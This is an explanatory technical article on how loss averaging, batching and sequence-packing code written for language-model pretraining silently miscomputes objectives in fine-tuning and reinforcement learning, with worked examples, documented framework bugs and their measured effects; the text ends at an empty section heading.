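# Assumptions that silently break when pretraining code is reused for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

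## What pretraining code takes for granted

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first pretrain the network on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, such as web pages, scientific papers and code. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses much smaller collections of example answers, comparisons between answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check. The network and most of the arithmetic are the same in both phases, so engineers tend to reuse the training program.

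Parts of that program give the right result only on data shaped like pretraining data. On other data the program still runs, but it minimizes a different objective, usually one close enough to the intended one that the difference is easy to miss.

### One training step

Graphics processors (GPUs) work best on rectangular blocks of numbers, but documents vary in length. Pretraining programs therefore ignore document boundaries when they divide text into training examples. They convert each document to tokens, add an end-of-text marker, join everything into one stream and cut the stream at regular intervals. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) describes this procedure for windows of T = 1,024 tokens. Window i takes the tokens at positions iT to iT + T − 1 of the stream as its input and those at positions iT + 1 to iT + T as its target, so the network has to predict the next token at each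 of the 1,024 positions.

Pretraining code cuts text wherever a sequence reaches its token limit, often mid-sentence, and one sequence can hold pieces of several unrelated documents. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), a study of the notation in pretraining corpora, reports that over 95% of pretraining tokens are at sequence lengths of 8,192 or less. It also notes that the released scripts for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, confine attention to one document at a time only in a late stage with much longer sequences.

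Engineers cut text this way to save compute. DeepMind's training recipe for Gopher, described in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), discards any final piece shorter than 2,048 tokens to avoid wasting compute on padding, the filler that brings short sequences up to length. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) likewise gives efficient hardware use as the reason for its 4,096-token chunks. Neither explanation mentions the loss. Equal lengths also make the loss average correct, but only as a by-product, which may be why so little code checks for it.

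At each position, the program takes the probability p that the network gave to the token that came next and computes −log p. This value is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.61 for a probability of 0.01. The loss is the average of −log p across positions. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a handbook on training with many GPUs, divides the training step into a forward pass that runs the text through the network, a backward pass that computes the gradient (how the loss would change with each weight), and an optimizer step that uses the gradient to adjust the weights.

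Recent models train on batches of 4 to 60 million tokens per update, by the handbook's estimate, which is more than any single GPU can hold at once. With gradient accumulation, a GPU processes the batch in small parts, called micro-batches, one after another, and adds up their gradients before updating the weights. Data parallelism divides the batch among several workers, called ranks, which each process different micro-batches on their own copy of the network and then average their gradients. The handbook's example uses both methods to process a batch of 4 million tokens, made up of 1,024 sequences of about 4,000 tokens each. Each of 128 GPUs processes four micro-batches of two sequences per update.

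### Why a plain average is exact

Suppose four ranks each hold two sequences of 4,096 tokens, so each rank has 8,192 loss tokens (tokens whose prediction error enters the loss). If the average losses on the four ranks are 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6, the program averages them and gets 2.3. The total loss over all tokens is 16,384 + 18,022.4 + 19,660.8 + 21,299.2 = 75,366.4, which divided by 32,768 tokens is also 2.3. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the weight update is exact as well.

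With R ranks, a plain average of the per-rank mean losses gives each token on a rank with n loss tokens a weight of 1/(R × n). The token mean weights all N loss tokens in the batch equally, at 1/N. The two weights agree for every token only if every rank has N/R loss tokens. The same algebra applies to gradient accumulation, with micro-batches in place of ranks.

When every row of data has the same length, miscounting the tokens does little harm. In the current Transformers documentation, Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* notes that shifting the labels leaves position 0 of each sequence without a target, so a row of 4,096 tokens has 4,095 predictions. A program that divided by 4,096 would shrink the whole gradient by about 0.024% without changing the relative weight of any token. If the rows had different lengths, the same error would shrink the contribution of short rows the most.

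A library usually handles the averaging across ranks, so users don't see it. PyTorch, the framework under most of this software, averages gradients between machines. Its documentation warns that if the loss is summed over the batch rather than averaged, as is usual, the gradient will be M times too small on M machines. An answer in the forum thread *Yet another question on DistributedDataParallel and gradient averaging* attributes the default to the assumption that every rank has the same batch size. In pretraining, it makes no difference whether "batch size" means sequences or tokens, since one is a fixed multiple of the other. Once the rows are uneven, ranks can hold the same number of sequences but very different numbers of loss tokens.

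NVIDIA's Megatron Core, one of the main pretraining libraries, has a switch named calculate_per_token_loss that divides the loss by the actual number of non-padded tokens in the global batch. According to the reference page *core.transformer.transformer_config*, the switch is off by default, "assuming all tokens are non-padded". Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found three post-training frameworks computing the loss as an average of averages, an error they describe as "inherited from pretraining codebases".

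### What post-training feeds into the same loop

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first, and trains the model to reproduce the good answers in a set of conversations. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists what changes in the code. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, but a loss mask, an array of zeros and ones, excludes the prompt from the loss because the model needs to learn to answer questions rather than predict them. The batches are also smaller. For each update of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, developers used 1,024 full rows of 4,096 tokens in pretraining and 256 prompts in post-training, without filling the rows.

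Preference optimization trains on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, a response that people or another model preferred, and one they rejected. Developers can train a separate reward model on these comparisons and then optimize the language model against it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Its loss falls when the language model makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference copy of the language model. DPO computes this loss per pair, and the two responses in a pair rarely have the same length.

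In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates the responses, and a grader, often a program that checks the final answer, scores them. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Accumulation in RLHF* defines the advantage as the response's score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 responses are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, the correct ones get an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct responses more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely.

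Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, re-ran the last part of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining, called mid-training, and then its complete post-training recipe. Their settings allow a comparison on a single model:

| Stage | Batch | Maximum length | What enters the loss | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 512 sequences | 4,096 tokens, always reached | Nearly every token | A fixed corpus |
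| SFT | 128 sequences | 4,096 tokens | The assistant's tokens | Fixed example conversations |
| DPO | 128 pairs | 2,048 tokens | Both responses, as a comparison | Fixed pairs |
| RL | 48 prompts with 16 responses each, split over two updates | 2,048 for the prompt, 2,048 for the response | The generated tokens, weighted by advantage | The model being trained |

A mid-training update always covers 2,097,152 tokens. An SFT update has at most 524,288 loss tokens, and the actual number depends on which 128 conversations are drawn. In RL, the number depends on the model as well as the data, because each response ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches the length cap. That cap can be far higher than the one here. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports training its Instruct models with responses of up to 8,000 tokens for the smaller model and 16,000 for the larger.

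### The assumptions

| Assumption | Why it holds in pretraining | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Every micro-batch and rank has the same number of loss tokens | All rows are full and all positions count | SFT, on almost every step; RL |
| Every sequence has the same length | The program cuts the stream at fixed intervals | SFT, preference optimization and RL, where examples end where they end |
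| Every token is a target | Ordinary text has no part that the model should not learn to predict | SFT, preference optimization and RL, which mask prompts and padding |
| Every token has the same weight | The loss is one average over all tokens | Preference optimization, which weights by pair; RL, which multiplies by an advantage that can be negative |
| Each update covers a steady number of tokens | The batch is a fixed number of full rows | SFT, when the batch size counts examples; RL, where response lengths also drift as the model changes |
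| The data do not depend on probabilities that the model itself computes | The corpus exists before training starts | RL, where the model samples its own training text |

Engineers can restore one of these conditions without restoring the others. The SFT recipe in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) packs several conversations into each sequence of 131,072 tokens, which makes sequence lengths much closer to equal. But the loss covers only the assistant's part of each conversation, so the number of tokens that count toward it varies from one packed sequence to the next. This difference from pretraining is probably the easiest to overlook, because the arrays have the same shape.

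The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and the right value depends on the number of tokens per update, because larger batches give less noisy gradients and tolerate larger steps. Lambert says Olmo 3 could use a higher SFT learning rate than OLMo 2 (5 to 8 × 10⁻⁵, against 1 × 10⁻⁵) partly because its software packs examples together, so each update contains more useful tokens. A rate tuned on packed data may therefore be too high for the same data unpacked, even if the batch size in the configuration file is the same.

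The last assumption in the table, unlike the others, concerns where the data come from. Banaei and colleagues could reconstruct the entire order of OLMo's mid-training data from one random seed, because the loader shuffles once at the start and update u reads the same 512 sequences regardless of how many GPUs are used. This is impossible in RL, because the text for a late update does not exist until the earlier updates have produced the model that will generate it. Most RL systems also use one program, the sampler, to generate the text and another, the trainer, to compute gradients on it, so the two programs must compute matching probabilities for the same text.

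Pretraining doesn't fully meet all of these conditions either. OLMo's trainer masks the loss of any chunk in which a short run of tokens repeats at least 32 times in a row. This filter masked 43 of the 24,081 chunks that Banaei and colleagues inserted into the training data. Two of the inserted documents had only one chunk each, and both chunks were masked, so the model learned nothing from those documents. Because the filter masked less than 0.2% of the chunks, its effect on the averages is negligible.

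### Silent errors

A broken assumption is silent if the program does not crash, the loss falls as it should, and the finished model writes sensible text. In SFT, the loss still falls when the weights are wrong because it is still an average of the same prediction errors, and all the weights are positive. Reducing it makes the model better at predicting the answers, but puts more emphasis on some answers and less on others than intended. Engineers have even less of a check in RL, because they watch the reward instead of the loss, and the reward can rise under many slightly wrong objectives.

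The best-measured example is a programming error in DeepSpeed, a library that helps large models fit into GPU memory. In a mode that keeps the optimizer in the computer's main memory, the code copied over only the first micro-batch's gradient. With eight micro-batches per update, seven eighths of the data would have had no effect. The error entered the code in September 2024. When Limozin and colleagues fixed it, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter math model after SFT rose from 48.3 to 53.4. Before the fix, several research groups had published new training methods that appeared to beat the standard recipe, partly because the bug had lowered the standard recipe's scores. The loss curve was at the wrong level and the gradients were too small, but this was visible only in comparison with a correct run from a different framework. The bug would also have harmed pretraining with the same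 settings, so it isn't an example of a broken pretraining assumption, but it shows how large an error can be while training still looks normal.

Banaei and colleagues had a milder problem in pretraining code. Their configuration file set the strength of the z-loss, a small penalty that keeps the network's raw output scores from growing too large, to 10⁻⁵. The trainer never passed this value to the loss function, which used its default of 10⁻⁴ instead, so the run finished with a penalty ten times as strong as configured.

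### Bugs and choices

Some unusual loss weightings are valid choices about what the model should learn. Suppose a batch holds two responses, one of 10 tokens and one of 990. Under the token mean, the short response gets 1% of the weight in the loss. Under the sequence mean, which averages within each response first, it gets half. The sequence mean makes sense if every response should matter equally, and the token mean if every token should. Fireworks AI, which sells model training as a service, lets its customers decide whether to divide by tokens or by sequences.

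Code has a bug when it does not compute the objective that its documentation or its users state. In the same two-response example, if each rank is averaged separately, the short response gets half the loss when the two responses are on different ranks, but 1% when they share one. Both figures result from how the examples were assigned to machines, not from anyone's choice. So if an example's weight changes with the number of GPUs or the size of the micro-batches, and the stated objective mentions neither, the code has a bug. In *Bugs in LLM Training*, Daniel and Michael Han (2024) applied the word to gradient accumulation on these grounds, since the technique is supposed to reproduce the result of one large batch.

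Because the definition depends on what people have stated, some cases are awkward. Banaei and colleagues list the objective in OLMo 2's official SFT recipe as "mean per micro-batch". Code that computes this matches the description, even though an example's weight still depends on the other examples in its micro-batch. The same code would be a bug in a project whose paper reports a token mean. GRPO's formula divides each response's contribution by the response's length, which critics regard as a bias. A program that omits the division departs from the published objective but may train a better model.

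## Averaging the loss when batches hold different numbers of training tokens

The best-documented weighting error in fine-tuning code comes from averaging averages. Suppose a program processes a batch in K parts, which may be micro-batches, ranks or a combination of the two. Part k has n_k loss tokens, and S_k is the sum of their losses. The token mean is

(S₁ + S₂ + … + S_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

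Code carried over from pretraining takes the average within each part first and then averages the K results:

(S₁/n₁ + S₂/n₂ + … + S_K/n_K) / K

As shown earlier, a token in part k then has a weight of 1/(K × n_k) instead of 1/N. Dividing the first weight by the second gives (N/K) / n_k, the average number of loss tokens per part divided by the number in the token's own part. A token therefore counts more when its part has fewer loss tokens, and counts double when its part has half the average number.

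### A short and a long response

A batch contains two responses, one of 20 tokens and one of 1,980. In a single micro-batch, each token has a weight of 1/2,000, so the short response has 1% of the total. If the GPU has too little memory for both, the program puts them in separate micro-batches that each get half the weight. The short response's share then rises to 50%, although the data, learning rate and nominal batch size are unchanged. Each of its tokens now has a weight of 1/40, which is 50 times too much, while each token of the long response has a weight of 1/3,960, about half what it should be. A token in the short response therefore counts 99 times as much as one in the long response.

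With more responses, the grouping matters too. Here are four ways to process a batch of 20, 1,980, 1,000 and 1,000 tokens:

| How the program groups the responses | Weight of the 20-token response |
|---|---|
| All four together | 0.5% |
| 20 with 1,980; 1,000 with 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 20 with 1,000; 1,980 with 1,000 | 0.98% |
| Each one alone | 25% |

The two middle rows use the same micro-batch size and hardware. They differ only in how the data loader shuffled the examples, which is enough to double the weight of the short response. The weight of a short refusal among long answers depends on shuffle order in the same way.

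Larger micro-batches make the error smaller, because long and short examples partly cancel out. With randomly drawn examples, the relative spread of n_k is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples per micro-batch. In *Online Dynamic Batching with Formal Guarantees for LLM Training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the spread of example lengths, as the standard deviation divided by the mean, in three public fine-tuning datasets. It was 0.29 for LLaVA, 0.48 for UltraChat and 1.00 for ShareGPT4o. In UltraChat, an example one standard deviation shorter than average has 52% of the average length, so if it is alone in a micro-batch, its tokens count 1.9 times as much as they should. With 16 examples per micro-batch, the spread drops to 0.12, and the tokens in a micro-batch one standard deviation below average count only 14% more than they should. These lengths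 include the prompts, so the spread of the loss tokens alone will differ somewhat. The error is therefore worst for people with little GPU memory, who run one example at a time and accumulate over many steps.

### How developers found it

Zhaofeng Wu first reported the problem in 2021. Little changed until October 2024, when Benjamin Marie rediscovered it and Daniel and Michael Han, who develop the fine-tuning library Unsloth, set out to reproduce it. They kept the total batch at 16 examples and tried five ways of splitting it, from one micro-batch of 16 to 16 micro-batches of one. All five runs should have produced the same loss curve, but runs with more accumulation steps had higher loss.

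The denominator caused the gap. When the Hans removed it and trained on the plain sum of the token losses, all the curves matched. Rounding errors, a popular explanation at the time, would have survived that change. Computers store gradients with limited precision, so adding up sixteen of them introduces more rounding than computing one, but other researchers had already accumulated the gradients in 32-bit precision and still seen the gap.

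They also checked whether the error changed the trained weights. For each split, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights trained in place of the full network, and measured its L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) from the adapter trained on the undivided batch. The distance grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of accumulation steps rose, and the Hans attributed 0.0068 of it to rounding. So the wrong denominator moved the weights roughly three to four times as far as rounding did. The Hans also write that their repair cuts the distance by more than a factor of ten, which is hard to reconcile with a rounding error of 0.0068, since 0.0286 is only about four times that. The finished models differed, but we can't conclude that the naive ones were worse without the overall size of the adapters' weights or any test scores.

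The Allen Institute for AI ran into the same error while developing *Tülu 3* (2024), an openly documented post-training recipe. Its researchers noticed a performance gap between models fine-tuned in their own framework and models fine-tuned with other software on TPUs, Google's AI chips. They traced most of the gap to how the loss was averaged over accumulation steps and devices, and switched to a summed loss with its own learning rate. The error could not have been seen in a single training run. The Hans found it by comparing splits of one batch, and the Tülu team found it by comparing two programs.

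In the Hacker News discussion of Daniel and Michael Han's article, one commenter called the old behavior a feature rather than an error, because it gives every example the same weight, while the repaired code gives every token the same weight. Another replied that there is no real choice, because only the repaired version maximizes the probability of the data. That overstates the case, since people can have good reasons to weight examples equally. But the old code weights examples equally only when every part of the batch holds exactly one. Weighting either examples or tokens equally would give two 1,000-token responses the same weight, but in the third row of the table above, the one that shares a micro-batch with the 20-token response gets 49% and the other gets 17%.

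### Is the naive loss always higher?

Daniel and Michael Han's article ends with a proof that naive accumulation always gives a higher loss than a full batch when the sequence lengths differ. It takes two micro-batches of two sequences each, with A tokens in one micro-batch and B in the other, and replaces the total loss of each sequence by the average over all four. The ratio of the naive loss to the correct loss then simplifies to

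(A + B)² / (4AB)

This ratio is never below 1, because (A + B)² − 4AB = (A − B)². The Hans check this with four sequences of m tokens, lengthening one by a small amount ε. The numerator then exceeds the denominator by exactly ε², as it also does if they shorten the sequence by ε instead.

The algebra is correct, but the result depends on the initial substitution, which assumes that every sequence has the same total loss whatever its length. A 20-token response would then have as much loss as a 1,980-token one, and 99 times as much loss per token. Real losses are sums over tokens and usually grow with length. If we instead make the more natural assumption that every token has the same loss, each part has the same average, and the naive loss equals the token mean no matter how uneven the parts are.

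The general relation is short. Write a_k for the average loss S_k/n_k in part k, and n̄ for the average number of loss tokens per part. Then

mean of means − token mean = −Cov(n_k, a_k) / n̄

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if parts with more tokens tend to have a higher loss per token. The naive loss is therefore too high when the short parts are harder to predict than the long ones, too low when they are easier, and right when length and difficulty are uncorrelated. Suppose the 1,980-token response has an average loss of 1.0 and the two responses sit in separate micro-batches:

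| Average loss of the 20-token response | Token mean | Mean of means |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.01 | 1.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.75 |

So the naive loss was probably higher in all of the Hans' experiments because of their data. One plausible reason is that the first tokens of an answer are harder to predict, since less of the answer precedes them, and they make up a larger share of a short answer. By contrast, when Limozin and colleagues fixed the averaging for long mathematical solutions, the logged loss fluctuated less from step to step but its mean did not change. The formula predicts this result if length and difficulty are nearly unrelated.

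In the middle row of the table, the naive program prints exactly the right loss, but its gradient is wrong because the short response contributes half of the gradient instead of 1%. Matching the reference loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the weighting is right, though a mismatch is good evidence that something is wrong.

### The repair

A program can only give every token a weight of 1/N if it knows N before it computes the first gradient. NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL*, part of the documentation for its reinforcement learning library, explains this with a batch of 16 loss tokens that falls into micro-batches of 10 and 6. Averaging the two averages gives the tokens in the larger micro-batch 0.8 times their proper weight and those in the smaller one 1.33 times. To avoid this, each micro-batch needs to know how many tokens the others hold. On each of D ranks, the repaired step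 looks like this:

```
n = number of loss tokens in all of this rank's micro-batches
N = sum of n over all D ranks

for each micro-batch:
    S = sum of the losses of its loss tokens
    loss = S / N * D
    add the gradient of loss to the stored gradient

average the stored gradients over the D ranks
update the weights
```

The factor D cancels the division by D that occurs when the library later averages the gradients over the ranks. With the 20-token and the 1,980-token response on two ranks, each token enters its rank's loss with a weight of 2/2,000, and the averaging reduces this to 1/2,000. The repair adds little work, since the program just has to load the labels for the whole update in advance and exchange one number between ranks. It also handles micro-batches with no loss tokens, which can occur when truncation cuts off the answer. Such a micro-batch contributes 0/N, where the old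 code would compute 0/0.

Li and colleagues reach the same result by rescaling each rank's average loss. Their system forms batches during training, so each rank may process a different number of examples. They multiply each rank's average loss by D × t_r/T, where t_r is the number of tokens on rank r and T is the number on all ranks. Since the average is S_r/t_r, the product is D × S_r/T, as in the pseudocode. They also considered weighting each rank by its number of examples, which is simpler but gives the token mean only if the average example length is the same on every rank.

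AReaL, inclusionAI's reinforcement learning system, makes the correction explicitly. It weights each micro-batch by its share of the total and, if the user sets the normalization scope to "global", multiplies by the number of ranks. According to a comment in the code, this multiplication cancels the averaging that Megatron applies afterwards.

### How the repair goes wrong

Because the division now happens in a new place, it is easy to leave the old one in. Hugging Face's Trainer used to divide the loss by the number of accumulation steps and still does in some cases. If a program divides by the global token count and then by 16 accumulation steps, the gradient is 16 times too small. Leaving out the factor D has the same kind of effect. These mistakes are comparatively mild because all tokens keep the right weight relative to one another. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each gradient by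 a running estimate of its typical size, so a constant factor mostly cancels out. The factor still affects gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a fixed length, because a gradient 16 times too small may never reach the limit. The logged loss is usually off by the same factor, which makes the mistake fairly easy to notice.

Counting tokens on only one rank is harder to spot. Each rank then divides by the number of tokens in all of its own micro-batches, which makes gradient accumulation exact, so any test on a single GPU will pass. But the average over ranks is still a mean of means. If the 20-token response is on one rank and the 1,980-token response is on another, the short one again gets 50% of the weight. The opposite mistake is to count across ranks but separately for each micro-batch. Limozin and colleagues' pseudocode for the framework OpenRLHF sums the counts over all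 ranks and has no loop over micro-batches. They write that the counts must cover all ranks and micro-batches, but a developer who ran those lines once per micro-batch would fix only the averaging across ranks.

The count also has to reach the code that computes the loss. Hugging Face's Transformers passes it as an argument named num_items_in_batch. If a user supplies a custom loss function that doesn't take this argument, the Trainer divides by the number of accumulation steps instead, which restores the mean of means without raising an error. Another commenter on Hacker News pointed out in October 2024 that Transformers keeps a separate copy of the code for each model, so developers had to apply the fix to every model individually. An update to the library could therefore fix one model but not another.

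The way to count loss tokens also depends on the type of model. For models that predict the next token, Hugging Face's Trainer counts the shifted labels, whether the Trainer or the code that assembles the batch shifts them. For other kinds of loss, such as classification, it counts all the labels. A developer who uses one model type's counting method for another will get a slightly wrong denominator.

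### Which programs have the repair

On October 17, 2024, two days after publishing their article, the Hans added a note saying that they had worked with Hugging Face on a fix for its trainers. Other frameworks took longer. According to Limozin and colleagues, the developers of verl, a widely used reinforcement learning framework that also does SFT, fixed the error in November 2025. In April 2026, Limozin and colleagues still found it in OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory, and sent OpenRLHF's developers a fix.

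It is unclear whether OpenRLHF has adopted that fix. Its project page has news up to September 2026 and does not mention the fix. The manual for version 0.10.2, *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)*, lists no SFT trainer option for averaging the loss, although the reinforcement learning trainer has one, with a token mean as the default and a sequence mean as the alternative. The fix may still have been made, since correcting the default behavior requires neither an option nor an announcement. Anyone who relies on OpenRLHF for SFT can check by reading the loss function or testing it.

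It is also unclear whether LLaMA-Factory's built-in trainer has changed since April, but users can get a correct token mean through the add-on by Li and colleagues, which rescales the loss with its own token counts. Megatron users have to turn on the per-token switch described earlier. Anyone who reuses a pretraining configuration for SFT without changes will get the mean of means.

### What it costs

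Limozin and colleagues have measured the damage most carefully. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model that had already seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining, on about 46,000 problems with solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Training took three passes over the data with 64 examples per update. OpenRLHF had the averaging error, and the DeepSpeed library underneath it had the optimizer bug described earlier. The researchers repaired each on its own and then both together, trained three models per version with different random seeds, and also trained three in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge:

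| Version | Average score | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Averaging repaired | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| Optimizer repaired | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| verl | 53.8 | 0.1 |

The optimizer bug accounts for 5.1 of the 5.7 points. DeepSpeed dropped gradients according to their position in the queue, regardless of the examples' lengths, so this bug is not a weighting error. Attributing all 5.7 points to incorrect averaging overstates the effect of that averaging roughly tenfold.

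Fixing the average added 0.8 points with the optimizer bug present and 0.6 points after the bug was fixed. The 0.8-point gain is no larger than the variation between the runs in that comparison. The 0.6-point gain is slightly larger than the variation between its runs, but each version was run three times, and the individual benchmarks do not all agree. With the optimizer fixed, correcting the average raised the score on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, by 1.3 points and lowered the score on AIME 2024 by 0.2. The fix probably has a small benefit, but the experiment does not firmly establish it.

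The averaging error may not always be this small. The solutions in the training data were nearly all long. They averaged about 4,200 tokens, and the dataset's creators had removed everything above 8,192, so no solution could be much more than twice the average length. A general SFT mixture combines one-line answers with long essays and programs, so the weights can be off by far larger factors. The benchmarks also tested only the kinds of problems that fill the dataset, so a change in how the model handles rare short examples would hardly have affected the scores. No comparably careful experiment exists for mixed data.

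### Where the gradients went

In the runs with the optimizer bug, the GPU correctly added up the gradients of successive micro-batches. But the instruction to copy them to the optimizer in main memory was in a branch that ran only for micro-batch 0.

The branch came from an attempt to fix gradient accumulation. According to DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, the micro-batch counter started at 0 in the first update but was reset to −1 afterwards. With four micro-batches, it ran from 1 to 4 in the first update and from 0 to 3 in later ones, so the program copied gradients at the wrong moments. The developers made the counter consistent and rewrote the condition for copying, but the new condition was wrong in a different way. Someone pointed this out in a comment on the change, according to DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, the note that accompanies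 Limozin's repair. The bug still stayed in the code for about a year and a half. The repair moves one function call out of the branch, and releases after version 0.18.9 include it.

Limozin and colleagues checked the repaired optimizer against two others that do not share the faulty code: DeepSpeed's own optimizer running entirely on the GPU, and the PyTorch optimizer that verl uses. The repaired optimizer matched both of them in average loss and gradient size. The averaging error showed up differently, making the loss curve noisy but having no visible effect on gradient size.

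Developers have since fixed two related bugs in DeepSpeed. One affected programs that run the backward pass several times per update but set DeepSpeed's number of accumulation steps to one. When the optimizer was in main memory, DeepSpeed kept only the last gradient and lost the earlier ones. DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* reports a test on a small network with four backward passes per update. Before the fix, some weights were off by 0.002, about twice the learning rate. Afterward, the difference was less than a hundred-millionth.

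The other bug also made the result depend on how the batch was split, as a mean of means does, but for an unrelated reason. In one mode, DeepSpeed averaged the gradients across ranks before adding the last micro-batch's gradient. Each rank updated only its own portion of the weights, so each weight received the last micro-batch's gradient from only one rank. With fewer micro-batches, the last one holds more of the data, so the error is larger. DeepSpeed's *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1* describes a test with a 64-million-parameter model on two GPUs. Over ten updates of 64 examples each, the average loss was 6.896 with 16 micro-batches per update and 6.999 with four. Without DeepSpeed, the same two splits gave 6.9035 and 6.9037. A developer who sees the loss change with the micro-batch size therefore can't assume that the token count is the cause. Replacing the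 average loss with a sum, as the Hans did, would make the curves coincide only if the denominator were the cause.

### Published comparisons built on faulty baselines

Mixed-policy methods, which combine imitation of expert solutions with reinforcement learning in a single stage, had appeared to beat the standard recipe of SFT followed by RL. Their developers ran them in verl, where the DeepSpeed bug could not occur, but took SFT baselines from OpenRLHF or LLaMA-Factory, so the bug lowered only the baselines' scores.

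Limozin and colleagues found that correcting SFT reversed the ranking on six mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 52.2 after SFT and 57.0 after SFT followed by RL, while the best published mixed-policy result was 53.2, from a method called SRFT. Even when they cut the RL stage from 500 steps to 50 and raised its learning rate, the standard sequence scored 55.6 and used less computation than either of the two mixed-policy methods they re-ran. On tests outside mathematics, SRFT still led, 62.5 to 59.9.

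The software bugs do not explain every weak baseline. SRFT's developers used a tenth of the other groups' learning rate and twice their batch size. When Limozin and colleagues applied those settings in verl, which had neither bug, SFT scored 48.3 instead of 53.8 on the benchmarks in the table above. The poorly chosen settings lowered the score as much as both bugs together, so nobody could tell from the score alone which was the cause.

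The gap was much wider with Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model trained on less mathematics. SFT followed by RL scored 43.7, while the best mixed-policy method scored 21.5. Earlier papers had given this model a simplified prompt because it seemed unable to follow the full one. After correct SFT it followed the full prompt, so Limozin and colleagues suspect that poor training, not a limitation of the model, had caused the problem. They did not train Llama with the bugs put back in, so it is unknown how much of the gap the bugs caused. They also took the Llama scores for three of the five methods from the original papers, which had used the simplified prompt.

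Limozin and colleagues also assume that two of the mixed-policy methods, ReLIFT and HPT, inherited the faulty pipeline. ReLIFT's developers used LLaMA-Factory but never released their SFT configuration, and HPT's developers gave no details of their SFT setup. Limozin and colleagues re-ran two of the methods, LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each, and LUFFY scored 46.3, compared with the 50.1 its developers had reported. The conclusion for Qwen doesn't depend on these re-runs, since the standard sequence also beats the higher published figures. All the training data were mathematical, neither model had more than 8 billion parameters, and nobody has yet tried a mixed-policy stage on top of a correctly fine-tuned model.

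## Packing, padding and truncating sequences of unequal length

Conversations differ in length, but GPUs need rectangular blocks. A fine-tuning program can pad short rows, pack several conversations into one row, or truncate long conversations at a limit. Most programs combine these methods, and each requires changes to code written for full rows.

Padding is the simplest method and wastes the most compute. *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (Krell, Perez and colleagues, 2021) found that half of the tokens in BERT's Wikipedia training set were padding at a row length of 512. The waste grows with row length. According to *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open reasoning model, putting one conversation in each row of 65,536 tokens would have made more than 95% of the tokens padding. Packing left fewer than three padding tokens per row.

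### Attention between unrelated conversations

Attention lets a token draw on other tokens in the same row. In models that predict the next token, a triangular mask lets each token attend to itself and everything before it, which in a packed row includes earlier, unrelated conversations. If an answer about cooking follows a conversation about taxes, the model learns to write the answer with the tax conversation in its context. An end token between the two marks the boundary but does not block attention.

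A block-diagonal mask does block it. Here is the mask for a two-token example A and a three-token example B, with a 1 wherever the token on the left may attend to the token at the top:

```
      A1  A2  B1  B2  B3
A1     1   0   0   0   0
A2     1   1   0   0   0
B1     0   0   1   0   0
B2     0   0   1   1   0
B3     0   0   1   1   1
```

The ordinary triangular mask would also have ones in the six cells at the bottom left. *OPT-IML* (2022), an early study of instruction tuning, reports that blocking those cells made training more stable and improved results.

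A full mask for a row of 65,536 tokens has 4.3 billion entries. Programs therefore often use variable-length attention kernels, which take a list of boundaries instead. In an example from LMSYS's *Power Up FSDP2 as a Flexible Training Backend for Miles* (2025), the list [0, 128, 384, 512] describes three sequences of 128, 256 and 128 tokens. The kernel computes attention only within each sequence.

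Position numbers should restart with each example, so the row above gets 0, 1, 0, 1, 2. BERT has a learned vector for every position, so without restarts, later examples in a row would begin with vectors normally used in the middle of a text. Most recent models use rotary embeddings, where position affects attention only through the distance between two tokens. With a correct mask, shifting a whole example by a constant changes the result only by rounding error.

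Even so, some software relies on the restarts to find the boundaries. Kundu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Efficiency Using Packing with Flash Attention*, describe how version 4.44 of Hugging Face's Transformers does this. Earlier versions offered packing but did not separate the examples. For a four-token and a five-token example, the arrays look like this:

```
tokens       10   11   12   13    30   31   32   33   34
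labels     -100   11   12   13  -100   31   32   33   34
positions     0    1    2    3     0    1    2    3    4
```

The label −100 excludes a position from the loss. Without the second −100, the model would be trained to predict the first token of the second example from the last token of the first. If a developer numbers the positions from 0 to 8, the library treats the row as one nine-token example, and attention crosses the boundary without an error message. The same can happen if the program supplies an ordinary all-ones attention mask, because the code described by Kundu and colleagues derives boundaries from positions only when there is no mask.

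### How much does the leak matter?

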